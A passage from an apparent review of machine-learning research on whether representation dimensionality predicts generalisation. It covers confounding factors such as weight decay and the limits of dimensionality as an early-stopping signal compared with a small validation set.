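Chou and colleagues obtained similar correlations from training and test images, so the choice between them seems less important for these results. It could matter more for networks close to neural collapse, because their activations cluster much more tightly for training images than for new ones.

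The hardest problem is that a third factor can affect both dimensionality and generalisation. If weight decay had a correlation of 0.95 with both effective dimension and accuracy on new classes, it could by itself produce a correlation of about 0.90 between the two, as high as the one for ResNet-18. Weight decay can also change different measures of dimensionality in opposite directions. It raised the effective rank of the output matrix in the language models, whereas stronger regularisation lowered the last-layer dimension in Brown and colleagues' image classifiers. In all five studies, the differences in dimensionality came from changes in architecture, data or training settings that could also affect performance directly.

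### Can dimensionality tell us when to stop training?

A correlation between dimensionality and generalisation across finished networks doesn't guarantee that dimensionality can show when to stop training a single network. Ansuini and colleagues followed a VGG-16 network through training on CIFAR-10 and found that the dimension of its last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose. The network didn't overfit substantially during the rise, so stopping at the minimum would have ended training too soon.

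The signal has worked best when some training labels are wrong. Ma and colleagues used the turning point in LID to decide when to change how the network trained. But in grokking, local dimension can rise long before the network generalises, so stopping training at the rise would prevent the improvement. A flat curve doesn't rule out overfitting either, because a network can overfit using directions its activations already occupy.

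Random fluctuations can also cause false alarms. Suppose a measure fluctuates around a constant level, and we stop training when it is more than two standard deviations above that level. Each check has about a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, so if we check once per epoch and the fluctuations are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 epochs is about 90%. Requiring several high values in a row would help, but to choose how many, we need test runs in which we already know when overfitting begins.

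A small validation set is usually simpler. Setting aside 1,000 of Conv4's 45,000 training images would measure an accuracy of 75% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Even wrong labels needn't spoil it. If 40% of the validation labels are randomly replaced with one of the nine wrong classes, a network with true accuracy A has an expected measured accuracy of

$$0.6A+\frac{0.4}{9}(1-A)\approx 0.04+0.56A.$$

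The measured accuracy is lower than the true accuracy, but both peak at the same epoch if the network's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors. The differences between epochs are also smaller, so detecting them takes more images.

Dimensionality therefore can't reliably replace a validation set in general. It can signal memorisation when someone has already calibrated the measure on similar networks and data, and effective rank can help to choose between self-supervised runs when there are no labels. For an ordinary classifier such as Conv4, a rising dimension count is a reason to check validation accuracy before deciding whether to stop training.
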